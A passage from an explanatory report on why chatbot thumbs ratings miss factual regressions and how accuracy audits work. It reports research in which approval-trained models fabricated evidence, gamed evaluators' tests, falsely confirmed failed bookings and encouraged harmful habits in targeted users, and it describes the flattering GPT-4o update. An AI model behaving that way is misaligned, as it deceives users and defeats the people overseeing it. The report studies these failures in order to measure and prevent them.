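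The other difficulties remain. A 1.1% drop in complaints about correct and believed answers would still hide the whole regression, because that figure depends on the ratio of the complaint rate for noticed errors to the rate for other answers, which hasn't changed. If n is zero, the extra errors still produce no extra complaints. The designer who believes the chatbot's July date may well write "Thanks, that's really helpful!", and a program that detects satisfaction would count the wrong answer as a success.

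#### The ChatGPT satisfaction classifier

OpenAI has used a similar method on a much larger scale. Chatterji and colleagues had GPT-5 read the message that followed a ChatGPT answer and label the interaction Good, Bad or Unknown. Good interactions were about three times as common as Bad ones in late 2024, and more than four times as common by July 2025.

The labels are hard to check because people often disagree on them. Three people labelled 149 messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their agreement had a κ (kappa) of 0.13, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5's agreement with the most common human label was about as low, at 0.14. When the same three people judged whether a message was related to work, their κ was 0.66.

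The people labelling satisfaction may have struggled partly because they could not see the chatbot's answer. They saw the user's message, a one-sentence summary of what came before it, and the user's next message. A message like "Make it shorter" could come from a user who is annoyed or one who is nearly finished. In the Cider Chat study, the two human readers saw the surrounding conversation, including the assistant's answers, and reached a κ of 0.72. However, they were judging tone, which is probably easier to judge than satisfaction.

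Chatterji and colleagues also compared GPT-5's labels with the 60,000 thumbs ratings. After a thumbs-up, GPT-5 labelled the interaction Good 9.5 times as often as Bad. After a thumbs-down, it chose Good and Bad about equally often. So the labels partly reflect satisfaction, but they miss much of the dissatisfaction that users express with the button. One possible reason is that users who press thumbs-down then move on to their next request, which may show no sign of dissatisfaction.

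Satisfaction varied by topic in a way that fits what is known about which errors users notice. The ratio of Good to Bad was lowest for multimedia, such as generating images (1.7), and technical help (2.7), where users can often see that something is wrong. Requests for information or advice were rated better than requests to produce something, in both GPT-5's labels and the thumbs ratings. ChatGPT may be better at answering questions than at drawing pictures, but users are also less likely to notice a wrong fact than a bad picture, and neither kind of feedback can distinguish between these explanations.

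#### What a complaint can add

Feedback in follow-up messages is also hard to interpret and detect. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 109 conversations by hand and found that more than half of users' messages later in a conversation contained feedback on the previous answer. Nearly all of it was negative, but their definition included rephrasing a request or asking for more detail. GPT-4o-mini, given complete conversations, found only about 36% of the feedback that human readers had found, and about 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. Praise was also an unreliable guide to quality, because some users praised the chatbot for going along with requests it should have refused.

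A complaint that explains what went wrong can be much more useful than a thumbs-down. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors, such as a reversed cause, a missing detail or a swapped name, in answers from OpenAI's o3 model. They asked other models to improve the answers with or without a comment explaining the mistake. A small model, Qwen3-8B, fixed 77.9% of the errors with the comment and 42.7% without it. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, fixed 95.6% with the comment and 86.3% without it.

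Complaints from real conversations also helped the stronger model, which resolved 89% of the problems with them and 70% without them, although people and the automated judge agreed only weakly on which of these problems counted as resolved. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that another model, when comparing answers, often failed to recognise the ones that feedback had fixed. When only one of two versions of the stronger model's answer to a real user had solved the problem, the comparing model preferred that version just 34% of the time. A company that replaced its users' complaints with automated judgements would therefore lose information.

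Some complaints reflect a personal preference rather than an error, so they still have to be sorted. For example, someone who wants a vegan version of a pasta recipe has not found an error in the original. The researchers had a model judge whether each real complaint would apply to everyone who asked the same question, and only 47.9% did. Every test also started with a problem that someone had already pointed out. The comments on the planted errors came from the same model that had planted them, so the noticing rate for those errors was effectively 1.

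## What happened when ratings were used to approve or train a model?

For an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, OpenAI used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as part of the training reward and as one of the measures it checked before release. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and then explained in some detail how it had come to approve the update.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

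Before the release, the new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody singled out flattery, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the new version.

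The release began on Thursday, April 24. By Sunday, staff monitoring early usage and user feedback could see something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The updated model agreed with users too much. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Ratings failed to reveal this serious quality problem and probably rewarded it. The case is only indirect evidence about factual accuracy, and OpenAI's account gives no figures on whether the update got more facts wrong. But excessive agreement leads to factual errors when a user is mistaken, because the chatbot repeats an error that the user already believes and is unlikely to notice.

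It is also unclear how much thumbs ratings contributed to the problem. OpenAI made several changes at once and did not publish how the ratings shifted before or after the release. User feedback also helped staff recognise the problem once everyone had the update. Perhaps users enjoy flattery in a single answer and notice it only after a few days.

OpenAI later committed to blocking releases over problems such as hallucination (stating false things as fact), even when A/B tests look good. Before that, it had used its hallucination tests more to track overall progress than to block releases. A less accurate version that users liked might therefore have passed the same review.

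### Faults that users noticed first

User feedback looks much more useful in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), which describes three bugs in the software that serves Claude:

- A routing bug sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer conversations. It appeared on August 5 and at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made it worse, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour.
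- A corruption bug appeared on August 25. It could put Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer, or obvious syntax errors into code.
- A compiler bug appeared at about the same time. When Claude chose its next word, this bug sometimes removed the most probable one from consideration.

Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the routing bug appeared, because complaints had become more frequent and persistent. It removed the corruption bug after eight days and deployed a fix for the routing bug after 30 days. The compiler bug stayed in one older model until September 12, when Anthropic noticed user reports that matched it.

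Stray Thai characters probably attract attention sooner than answers that are merely worse, but the difference may equally be due to the routing bug affecting few requests for most of those 30 days. With the rates from the earlier worked example (an error rate of 10% and n at 0.1), a fault that visibly ruined 0.8% of answers would raise the thumbs-down rate by about 4%, while one that visibly ruined 16% would raise it by about 85%.

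Anthropic's tests did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Each bug produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reported problems seemed random and inconsistent. When complaints spiked on August 29, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

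Anthropic says that reports of specific changes, examples of unexpected behaviour and patterns across different uses helped it investigate the bugs. It gives no thumbs-down rates in its post-mortem and does not say that a rise in them revealed any of the bugs. Privacy rules limit engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not reported as feedback. A thumbs-down can therefore still be valuable for leading staff to an example, even when they learn little from the overall rate.

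#### Claude Code in 2026

Something similar happened with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in spring 2026. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes.

| Change | In effect | What users noticed | What Anthropic's tests showed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model thought less by default, to shorten waiting times | March 4 to April 7 | It felt less intelligent | Slightly lower performance and much shorter waits on most tasks |
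| A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools | No problem in code reviews, automated tests or internal use |
| A new instruction limited the length of the model's messages | April 16 to April 20 | Not reported separately | No decline in several weeks of testing |

Anthropic again found the early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation, and at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's use reproduced the problems. Some staff were using a different version from customers, and two unrelated experiments had hidden the deletion bug from staff. A broader set of tests later showed that the length limit had lowered one score by 3%. Anthropic thanked users who had sent reports through the product's feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples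 online, and wrote that they "ultimately allowed us to identify and fix these problems".

The reduced thinking time is a different case. Anthropic's tests had detected a small loss of quality, and the company judged that faster answers were worth it. Users told the company they disagreed. User feedback is good evidence about this tradeoff because people know how much they mind waiting.

People outside the company can also look for changes in behaviour without collecting ratings. InfoQ (2026) describes an audit in which Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls (actions such as opening or editing a file). She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing first. According to InfoQ, Anthropic's post-mortem does not confirm all her claims, but the symptoms closely match.

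Complaints are less helpful when nobody can find the cause. In October 2025, OpenAI investigated reports that Codex, its programming assistant, had become worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex Team, 2025) reports no conclusive large fault, only several smaller ones and some shifts in behaviour. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by a user named johnzfitch, instead traces a regression to a security change in the October 1 release. The user reported this cause to OpenAI in January 2026. It isn't clear how many of the complaints it would explain.

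All these cases involve programming tools or faults with visible symptoms, so users were unusually well placed to notice something wrong. The cases are also a selected sample, because companies can write post-mortems only about problems that somebody has noticed. An update that made a model's answers about tax dates slightly less reliable might never have led to one.

### Training a model to win approval

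Post-mortems can't isolate the effect of training models for approval, because the companies changed several things at once. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to isolate it in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward approximates people's judgements.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem. The researchers relied on people who had read the passages without a time limit to establish the correct reading answers, and they ran an average of 34 tests on each program.

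The researchers then hired people to judge the models' work. For the reading task, 35 people recruited online, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from before or after training.

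| Task and source of the reward | Change in answers approved | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, people's judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences between chatbot answers | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

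True accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings. The last two columns cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. If rejecting a wrong answer counts as noticing the error, n fell from 0.59 to 0.35 in the first setting, from 0.53 to 0.30 in the second and from 0.70 to 0.52 in the third. These estimates are loose because some rejections were guesses. On the reading task, the evaluators did worse than chance after training, since random guessing would have approved only half of the wrong answers.

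Wen and colleagues examined how training changed the models' wrong answers. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. In one case, it made up economic statistics that an evaluator cited as a reason for agreeing. Wrong programs typically failed the evaluator's first test before training, but afterwards some passed all three to five tests. The programs were also harder to read after training, so evaluators had to rely more on their tests. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they had not become lazier.

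#### Doubts about the experiment

Part of this evidence is weaker than it looks. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the original study's code and found that it cut the reading passages so short that the model usually couldn't have known the answer. Using GPT-4o as a judge, they estimated that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the necessary information. The system that calculated the reward was not given the passage. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and could learn little except how to sound correct.

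The critics then repeated one of the two reading settings with a newer model and full passages, and let the model reason before answering. This time, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept their other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original result therefore seems fragile. The critics did not repeat the human study, the other reading setting or the programming experiment. They found shortened texts in the programming task too, but would be "somewhat surprised" if these explained most of the effect there.

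A longer version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that shortening texts is common in training, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward system because real people don't have time to check a long document for every answer. The original paper did not explain this choice.

The reply is partly right when the reward comes from ordinary users, because the designer with the tax question is in much the same position as a judge who never saw the passage. Giving the model shortened passages is harder to defend. A chatbot often has the information it needs, and then training can improve its ratings by making it right more often. The reading results are better evidence about questions that neither the model nor the rater can answer reliably.

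#### Simulated users who press the thumbs

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users, so the study can show how a given kind of feedback affects a model trained on it, but not how often real people give that feedback.

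In the most relevant setting, a user asks a chatbot to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure and tends to give a thumbs-down if the chatbot admits it. During training, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. The false confirmation earned a thumbs-up because the user would discover the problem only later.

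The researchers tried using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped most of the lying about bookings, but the trained model instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to recognise as a fault.

In another setting, simulated users asked for advice about harmful habits such as drug use, and only 2% of them gave a thumbs-up to encouragement. The model learned to recognise that 2% from the researchers' descriptions of them, encouraged their habits, and behaved well with everyone else. An average rating would not reveal this, because the 2% gave thumbs-ups and the other 98% got good answers. The trained model also scored no differently from the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

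Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected harmful behaviour and wrote the instructions that made the simulated users reward it. The result is still informative because models with safety training learned the behaviour within a few rounds, with only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward.

#### Meta's experiment with real reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes how Meta trained on reactions from users of its Meta AI chatbot, who gave a heart emoji to about 0.1% of messages. Meta trained a small model to predict which answers would get a heart, then used the predictions as a reward alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

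In a live A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight on predicted hearts raised the share of answers that received a heart by 9.7% (95% confidence interval roughly 1% to 19%), and a larger weight raised it by 28%. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, respectively. A model trained on paid annotators' preferences produced these scores, so they don't measure factual accuracy either.

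The answers became more cheerful. The model also started saying goodbye more, because people often give a heart when they say goodbye. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the small weight and 2.8% with the larger one. In some conversations, the version with the larger weight said goodbye at every turn, even though the user was still writing.

Meta used a small model to predict which of its chatbot's answers would receive hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in the share of answers that received hearts in A/B tests, so Meta proposed using it to help decide which versions to release. But the model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so a model can evidently predict this kind of approval very well without tracking accuracy. Meta's model may have lacked the knowledge to judge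 the facts, though, and hearts cluster in emotional conversations, where there are few facts to get wrong. Meta concluded that the predictor was probably useful only for tone and style, and recommended checking factuality separately.

### How selecting for approval can hide errors

Selecting for user approval can lower the share of errors that users notice, even if nobody intends to deceive them. When users notice an error, they are more likely to reject the answer, and training makes similar answers rarer. An error they miss doesn't count against the answer, so training doesn't discourage it.

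Suppose a model doesn't know the answer to a question and writes four wrong drafts. Users have a 0.6 probability of noticing the error in each draft, independently of the others. If the developer's scoring system picks a draft that looks right to users whenever there is one, they will notice an error only if all four drafts look wrong. This lowers the probability that they notice an error from 0.6 to 0.6⁴, or about 0.13, even though the answer they see is still wrong.

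Selection can also improve accuracy. Suppose that on easier questions, each draft has a 90% chance of being right, a 6% chance of containing an error users would notice and a 4% chance of containing one they would miss. Picking at random among the drafts that look right gives a correct answer about 96% of the time (0.90 ÷ 0.94). This reduces the share of wrong answers from 10% to about 4%, but users will miss almost all of the remaining errors.

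The effects in practice should be smaller, because real scoring systems are much less precise than this and a model that gets a question wrong once is likely to get it wrong again. Training can also reward features that make errors harder to notice, such as an assertive tone, and Hosking and colleagues found preliminary evidence of this. A/B tests could have a similar but slower effect if a company keeps releasing whichever version gets fewer thumbs-downs.

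A developer that has selected answers because people rated them highly should therefore be cautious about using the same kind of ratings to check them. Faults that arise later in the serving software are a partial exception, because training has not selected them to please people. The stray Thai characters in Claude's answers were one such fault, and training had not made them harder to notice.

### Ratings as one signal among several

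Companies that use ratings can reply that they don't rely on ratings alone, and that a thumbs-down usually does mean something went wrong, as OpenAI writes. The Claude cases support the second point for complaints in general, since users were right that the product had become worse and noticed problems that Anthropic's tests had missed. Data from Meta AI also suggest that a thumbs-down reflects something users care about. New users whose share of thumbs-downs was 10 percentage points higher had 7% lower odds of still being active in the second week. This is only a correlation, and people can leave for many reasons besides wrong answers.

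Meta's version with the smaller weight supports combining signals. It gained hearts with only a modest loss in helpfulness, and the researchers did not see the repeated goodbyes. The GPT-4o update is less encouraging. OpenAI also had several rewards, a range of tests and expert testers, but the tests did not measure the fault, and OpenAI overruled the testers who had sensed something was wrong.

Additional signals are most useful when at least one of them depends on whether the answer is true. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correctness instead of predicted human approval, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

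## What must be measured besides ratings?

To find out whether a new version of a chatbot makes more errors, a company can run an accuracy audit, which checks a sample of the chatbot's answers against the truth. The audit counts errors whether or not users noticed them, so it can detect a regression even when the noticing rate n is low.

### How an accuracy audit works

Suppose a company is running an A/B test of an old and a new version of a chatbot. Staff draw a random sample from all of each version's answers, including those that users neither rated nor complained about. They then remove anything that identifies the version and shuffle the answers together, so that graders who expect the new version to be better can't favour it.

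Graders check each claim against reliable sources or pass it to someone who knows the subject. They need a definition of "wrong" before they start, because a strict one like the Purdue study's gives a higher error rate than a lenient one. After the grading, staff look up which version produced each answer and compare the error rates.

An audit held to the same standards as the earlier tests of ratings needs about 3,800 answers per version to detect a rise in the error rate from 10% to 12%, if graders make no mistakes. A test based on thumbs-downs needed 43 million when users noticed a tenth of the errors.

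However, grading is slow. At the Purdue researchers' pace of about 25 minutes per answer, grading both samples would take about 3,200 hours, more than a year and a half of full-time work for one person. Many answers contain no factual claims to check. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found factual claims in only 12 answers from 50 conversations, and at that rate a company would have to sort through about 16,000 conversations per version. Staff would also have to read private conversations, which a company's privacy rules may not allow.

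In an overall error rate, a wrong film date counts as much as a wrong dose of a blood-pressure drug, and a random sample may contain very few questions about doses. A company can sample more answers on topics where errors are dangerous and report the error rates for those topics separately.

### Giving both versions the same questions

A company can often grade fewer answers if it asks both versions the same set of questions, because separate samples might give one version harder questions by chance. Staff can then look only at the "flips", the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. A test published by the statistician Quinn McNemar in 1947 checks whether the flips favour one version more than chance would explain.

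*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 questions and two methods of answering them. The methods agree on 11 questions. Of the other nine, the new method does better on eight and the old method on one. If each method were equally likely to do better on each of those nine questions, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time.

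The number of questions needed to detect a rise from 10% to 12% is approximately 7.85 × (share of questions that flip − 0.02²) ÷ 0.02². It depends on how similar the two versions are:

| Questions that only the new version gets wrong | Questions that only the old version gets wrong | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 400 |
| 4% | 2% | 1,200 |
| 6% | 4% | 2,000 |
| 10.8% | 8.8% | 3,800 |

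In the second row, sharing questions between the versions means graders would check 2,400 answers (two per question) instead of about 7,700. In the last row, the versions' errors are unrelated, so sharing questions doesn't reduce the number of answers they must check.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used this approach at Amazon to test changes that make models cheaper to run. One change to a small Llama model lowered its accuracy by 0.79 percentage points across several sets of questions. A drop that small could easily be mistaken for noise if the two scores came from separate samples. But because both versions answered the same questions, a result like this would occur by chance only about once in 60,000 tests. They also warn that tiny rounding errors can flip some answers even when the change should make no difference, so a few flips are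 no cause for alarm unless they mostly go one way.

One recommendation is to drop questions that are unlikely to flip. In one case, this removed almost half of a large exam set while keeping most of the questions that mattered. The trimmed set costs less to run, but its error rate no longer shows how often the model is wrong on the full set.

A fixed question set can also miss regressions in live use. People's questions change over time, and test questions tend to have definite answers and no earlier conversation. Developers who reuse the set may end up tuning the model to it. The test can miss faults in the serving software too. During Claude's routing bug, for example, a test on a healthy server would have shown nothing wrong.

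A company can avoid some of these problems by regularly drawing new questions from live traffic and putting them to both versions. This works best for the opening question of a conversation, because what a user writes next depends on the answer she got. To catch serving faults, the company still has to audit answers that users received.

### When graders make mistakes

Let sensitivity, Se, be the share of wrong answers that a grader marks as wrong, and let specificity, Sp, be the share of correct answers that the grader marks as correct. If the true error rate is e, then:

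measured error rate = e × Se + (1 − e) × (1 − Sp)

If Se and Sp are the same for both versions, the measured difference between the versions is the true difference multiplied by Se + Sp − 1.

Suppose a grader catches 80% of errors and wrongly objects to 10% of correct answers. Se is then 0.8, Sp is 0.9, and the factor Se + Sp − 1 is 0.7. True error rates of 10% and 12% become measured rates of 17.0% and 18.4%, so a rise of 2 percentage points looks like a rise of 1.4. The audit then needs about 11,700 answers per version, three times as many as with perfect grading.

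The same formula applies to thumbs-downs if users are treated as very poor graders. In the worked example with n at 0.1, users gave a thumbs-down to 0.47% of wrong answers and 0.3% of correct ones. The difference between these rates gives a factor of 0.0017, about 400 times smaller than the factor for the grader who misses a fifth of the errors.

A company that knows Se and Sp can calculate the true error rate by subtracting 1 − Sp from the measured rate and dividing the result by Se + Sp − 1. In the example, (0.17 − 0.10) ÷ 0.7 gives the true 10%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which comes from medical screening, for audits in which a language model grades the answers. People also grade some answers to estimate Se and Sp. In one of the paper's examples, they had to grade about 200 to get a 95% confidence interval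 narrower than 10 percentage points, even with no limit on how many answers the model graded. That interval is far too wide to measure a rise of 2 points.

#### Graders who are better at judging one version

The more serious problem is that a grader may be more reliable on one version than on the other. If the new version's errors are subtler and Se falls from 0.8 to 0.65 as a result, the measured error rate is 16.6% for the new version and 17.0% for the old one, so the less accurate version appears better. Ratings are misleading in the same way when n falls.

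Crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues ranked assertive and cautious answers in the wrong order. Graders can still notice an answer's tone when the version's name is hidden, so they should check each claim instead of judging the answer as a whole.

Model graders can fail in this way too. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two models grade answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to difficult exam questions. In biology, Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points, but the graders' raw marks put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting for grader error while assuming that the graders were equally reliable on both models made this worse, putting Gemma 33.0 and 21.8 points behind. Both graders were less reliable on Gemma, with sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 at 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen with one grader, and 0.18 and 0.53 with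 the other.

Biology was the worse of the two subjects that Fiedler examined in detail. In mathematics, the factor was between 0.40 and 0.67, but the raw marks showed Gemma about 4 points behind Qwen even though the two models were practically tied. Gemma and Qwen come from different companies, and graders may treat successive versions of one chatbot more alike. But a company can't assume that they do, especially if it has trained the new version to please people.

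The best results came from a method that uses human grades for each model separately. It starts with the accuracy that human graders measure in a small sample, then adjusts that figure using the model grader's marks on many more answers, giving those marks little weight if the grader is poor. In biology, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8.

#### Are people better graders?

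If people have to grade some answers anyway, a company may do better to use their grades directly. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. For each of seven model graders, a given number of human grades produced a more precise estimate when the researchers used those grades alone than when they used them to correct the model. The strongest graders, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came close to changing this, and on an easier set of questions a weaker model already had. (The "truth" in these tests was human preference, so they don't show how well the models detect factual errors.)

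The researchers' formula implies that if a chatbot is right 90% of the time, a grader that judges correct and incorrect answers equally well must be right about 93% of the time to be worth correcting.

Software can grade some answers easily but catches only certain errors. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications* examined problems that models had translated into formal languages for a program to solve. Of 1,495 wrong translations, 1,230 (82.3%) still ran, so a grader that only checked whether translations ran would have caught about 18% of the wrong ones.

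Human experts also have limits. In the planted-error study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, two trained annotators, one of them a specialist in code and mathematics, checked samples of the models' work. They had to mark some answers as outside their knowledge and could not guarantee that a revised answer contained no new errors. The researchers gave up on having people choose the better of two revisions because the answers were long and covered too many subjects. An audit therefore needs graders with different specialities, and it should give some answers to two graders to measure how often they disagree.

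### Can a model recognise a corrected answer?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether a model grader can tell that an error is gone. They began with answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming and mathematics, and had Gemini 3 Flash plant four kinds of error:

- It reversed cause and effect, for example by claiming that higher interest rates had forced up inflation.
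- It left out a crucial detail, so that a command meant to delete inactive users deleted all of them.
- It swapped a name, such as one software library for another.
- It reversed the logic, so that an installation went ahead only if the user was *not* an administrator.

People who checked 64 of the answers with planted errors agreed that 92.2% were now wrong. Planting errors worked much less well in creative writing, which the main results exclude.

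Two models then revised the faulty answers, and both fixed more errors when they had a comment explaining the mistake. Less helpful comments made a smaller difference. A bare "wrong" or "nope", which contains about as much information as a thumbs-down, raised the share of errors that the small model fixed by about 10 percentage points and the larger model's share by about 3. (The paper's text and tables disagree by a few points on the small model's results.)

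Finally, Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two revisions. The table covers only cases where the model fixed the problem when given the comment and failed to without it, so Gemini should always have picked the revision made with the comment.

| Source of the problem | Model that revised the answer | Cases | Judge preferred the corrected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error | Gemini 3 Flash | 205 | 54.6% |
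| Planted error | Qwen3-8B | 574 | 80.9% |
| Real user's complaint | Gemini 3 Flash | 215 | 34.0% |
| Real user's complaint | Qwen3-8B | 274 | 54.0% |

The judge preferred o3's original answers to the faulty copies 97% to 99% of the time, so it could evidently recognise the planted errors when the two answers were otherwise almost identical. Two revisions, however, also differ in style, and the models made more stylistic changes when they had no comment to guide them. The judge's instructions covered clarity, helpfulness and tone as well as accuracy, so it might have done better if they had covered only accuracy.

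Models also seem to have trouble judging errors they can't fix without help. Gemini 3 Flash judged 72.2% of Qwen's revisions correctly when it had needed a comment to fix the same error itself, and 87.7% when it had not needed one. A company that uses the same model to answer questions and grade the answers may therefore miss the errors the model is least able to avoid.

The figures for real complaints are less reliable than those for planted errors, because people agreed only weakly with the model that decided which revisions had fixed the problem (κ = 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors). For some real complaints, the judge may have been right to prefer the other answer.

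#### The disagreement about noisy feedback

In a 2025 study of chat logs, Liu and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about user feedback. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, either using the complaint or from scratch using only the original question. A scoring model preferred the complaint-based rewrite in 48% of comparisons when it could see the complaint, and in 19% when it could not.

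They then trained two small models on the rewritten answers from two collections of conversations. In three of four comparisons on a test of 80 short questions, training on complaint-based rewrites gave better results than training on answers written from scratch. On a test of longer, harder questions, it gave worse results in all four.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the complaints were useful and that the automated scoring missed the improvements. Their results make this plausible, but the two studies also differ in other ways. Don-Yehiya and colleagues discarded about half of the real complaints as matters of personal preference, while Liu and colleagues kept complaints of every kind. In the newer study, models given no comment still had to revise the faulty answer, whereas GPT-4o-mini in the older study could ignore it and start again. The newer study therefore shows that a complaint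 helps to repair a bad answer, but not that repairing it works better than starting over.

### Making ratings more informative

Companies can also change how they collect ratings, or measure n so that they know how to interpret them.

**Planted-error panels.** A company could plant known errors in chatbot answers, show the answers to a panel of paid, consenting participants, and count how many errors of each kind they report. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' data can't provide these figures, because the model that planted each error also wrote the comment about it. If n were 0.1, 400 judgements for one kind of error would give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 13%, or wider if each person judged several answers. The panel also needs to see correct answers, since people object to some of those too, as participants using the fictional chatbot Theta often did.

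Such a panel costs money, and the company has to tell participants the truth afterwards. It also can't reproduce ordinary use, because people who know that some answers are wrong will be more alert, and planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own. The study with Theta and the one by Yazan and colleagues tested the basic method, but neither compared its results with thumbs ratings in a live product. If a company combined a panel's estimates of n with an audit's count of each kind of error, it could predict how much a regression should raise the thumbs-down rate.

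A short question next to the thumbs about whether the user checked the answer could separate the ratings of people who looked it up from those of people who simply believed it. Suppose a tenth of users check, and they notice 60% of errors. A test restricted to them would need about 1.5 million of their answers per version, or 15 million from all users, compared with 43 million for an unrestricted test if the overall n is 0.1. But the extra question could make people less willing to rate, and they may misremember, check badly or give the answer that makes them look careful. The experiment with Theta did something similar by recording who opened a link, and those users gave wrong answers lower scores. A company can record this without asking, but it won't see a user open the tax agency's website in another window.

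**Separate buttons for "wrong" and "unhelpful"** would let users object to a long or preachy answer without making it look like an error. Suppose this cut negative ratings of correct and believed answers from 0.3% to 0.05%, while users still reported 2% of the errors they noticed. With n at 0.1, a test would need about 7 million answers per version instead of 43 million. Mistaken reports would also have to drop by about 8% to hide the regression, compared with 1.1% for ordinary thumbs-downs. The buttons are easy to build, but some users will press "wrong" when they merely dislike an answer, and errors that users don't notice will still go unreported.

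The screenshot experiment by Warren and colleagues suggests that asking a more specific question helps little when people can't judge the answer. Before participants learned the truth, their accuracy ratings for correct and incorrect answers differed by 0.16 standard deviations, and their overall impressions differed by 0.12. The experiment tested separate questions on a survey page, not separate buttons in a chatbot.

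People should also be asked for their impressions again after they learn whether the answer was right. When Warren and colleagues tested this, the gap in overall impressions became about 20 times as large. The researchers told participants the truth within minutes. A live chatbot could ask users a few weeks later whether an answer turned out to be correct, but many would ignore the question or still not know.

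The company could instead run an audit, tell users about any errors it found in their answers, and ask them to rate those answers again. It would not need these ratings to count the errors, but it would learn from them which errors had mattered to people. If the message reached the designer with the tax question before June 15, she could still pay on time.
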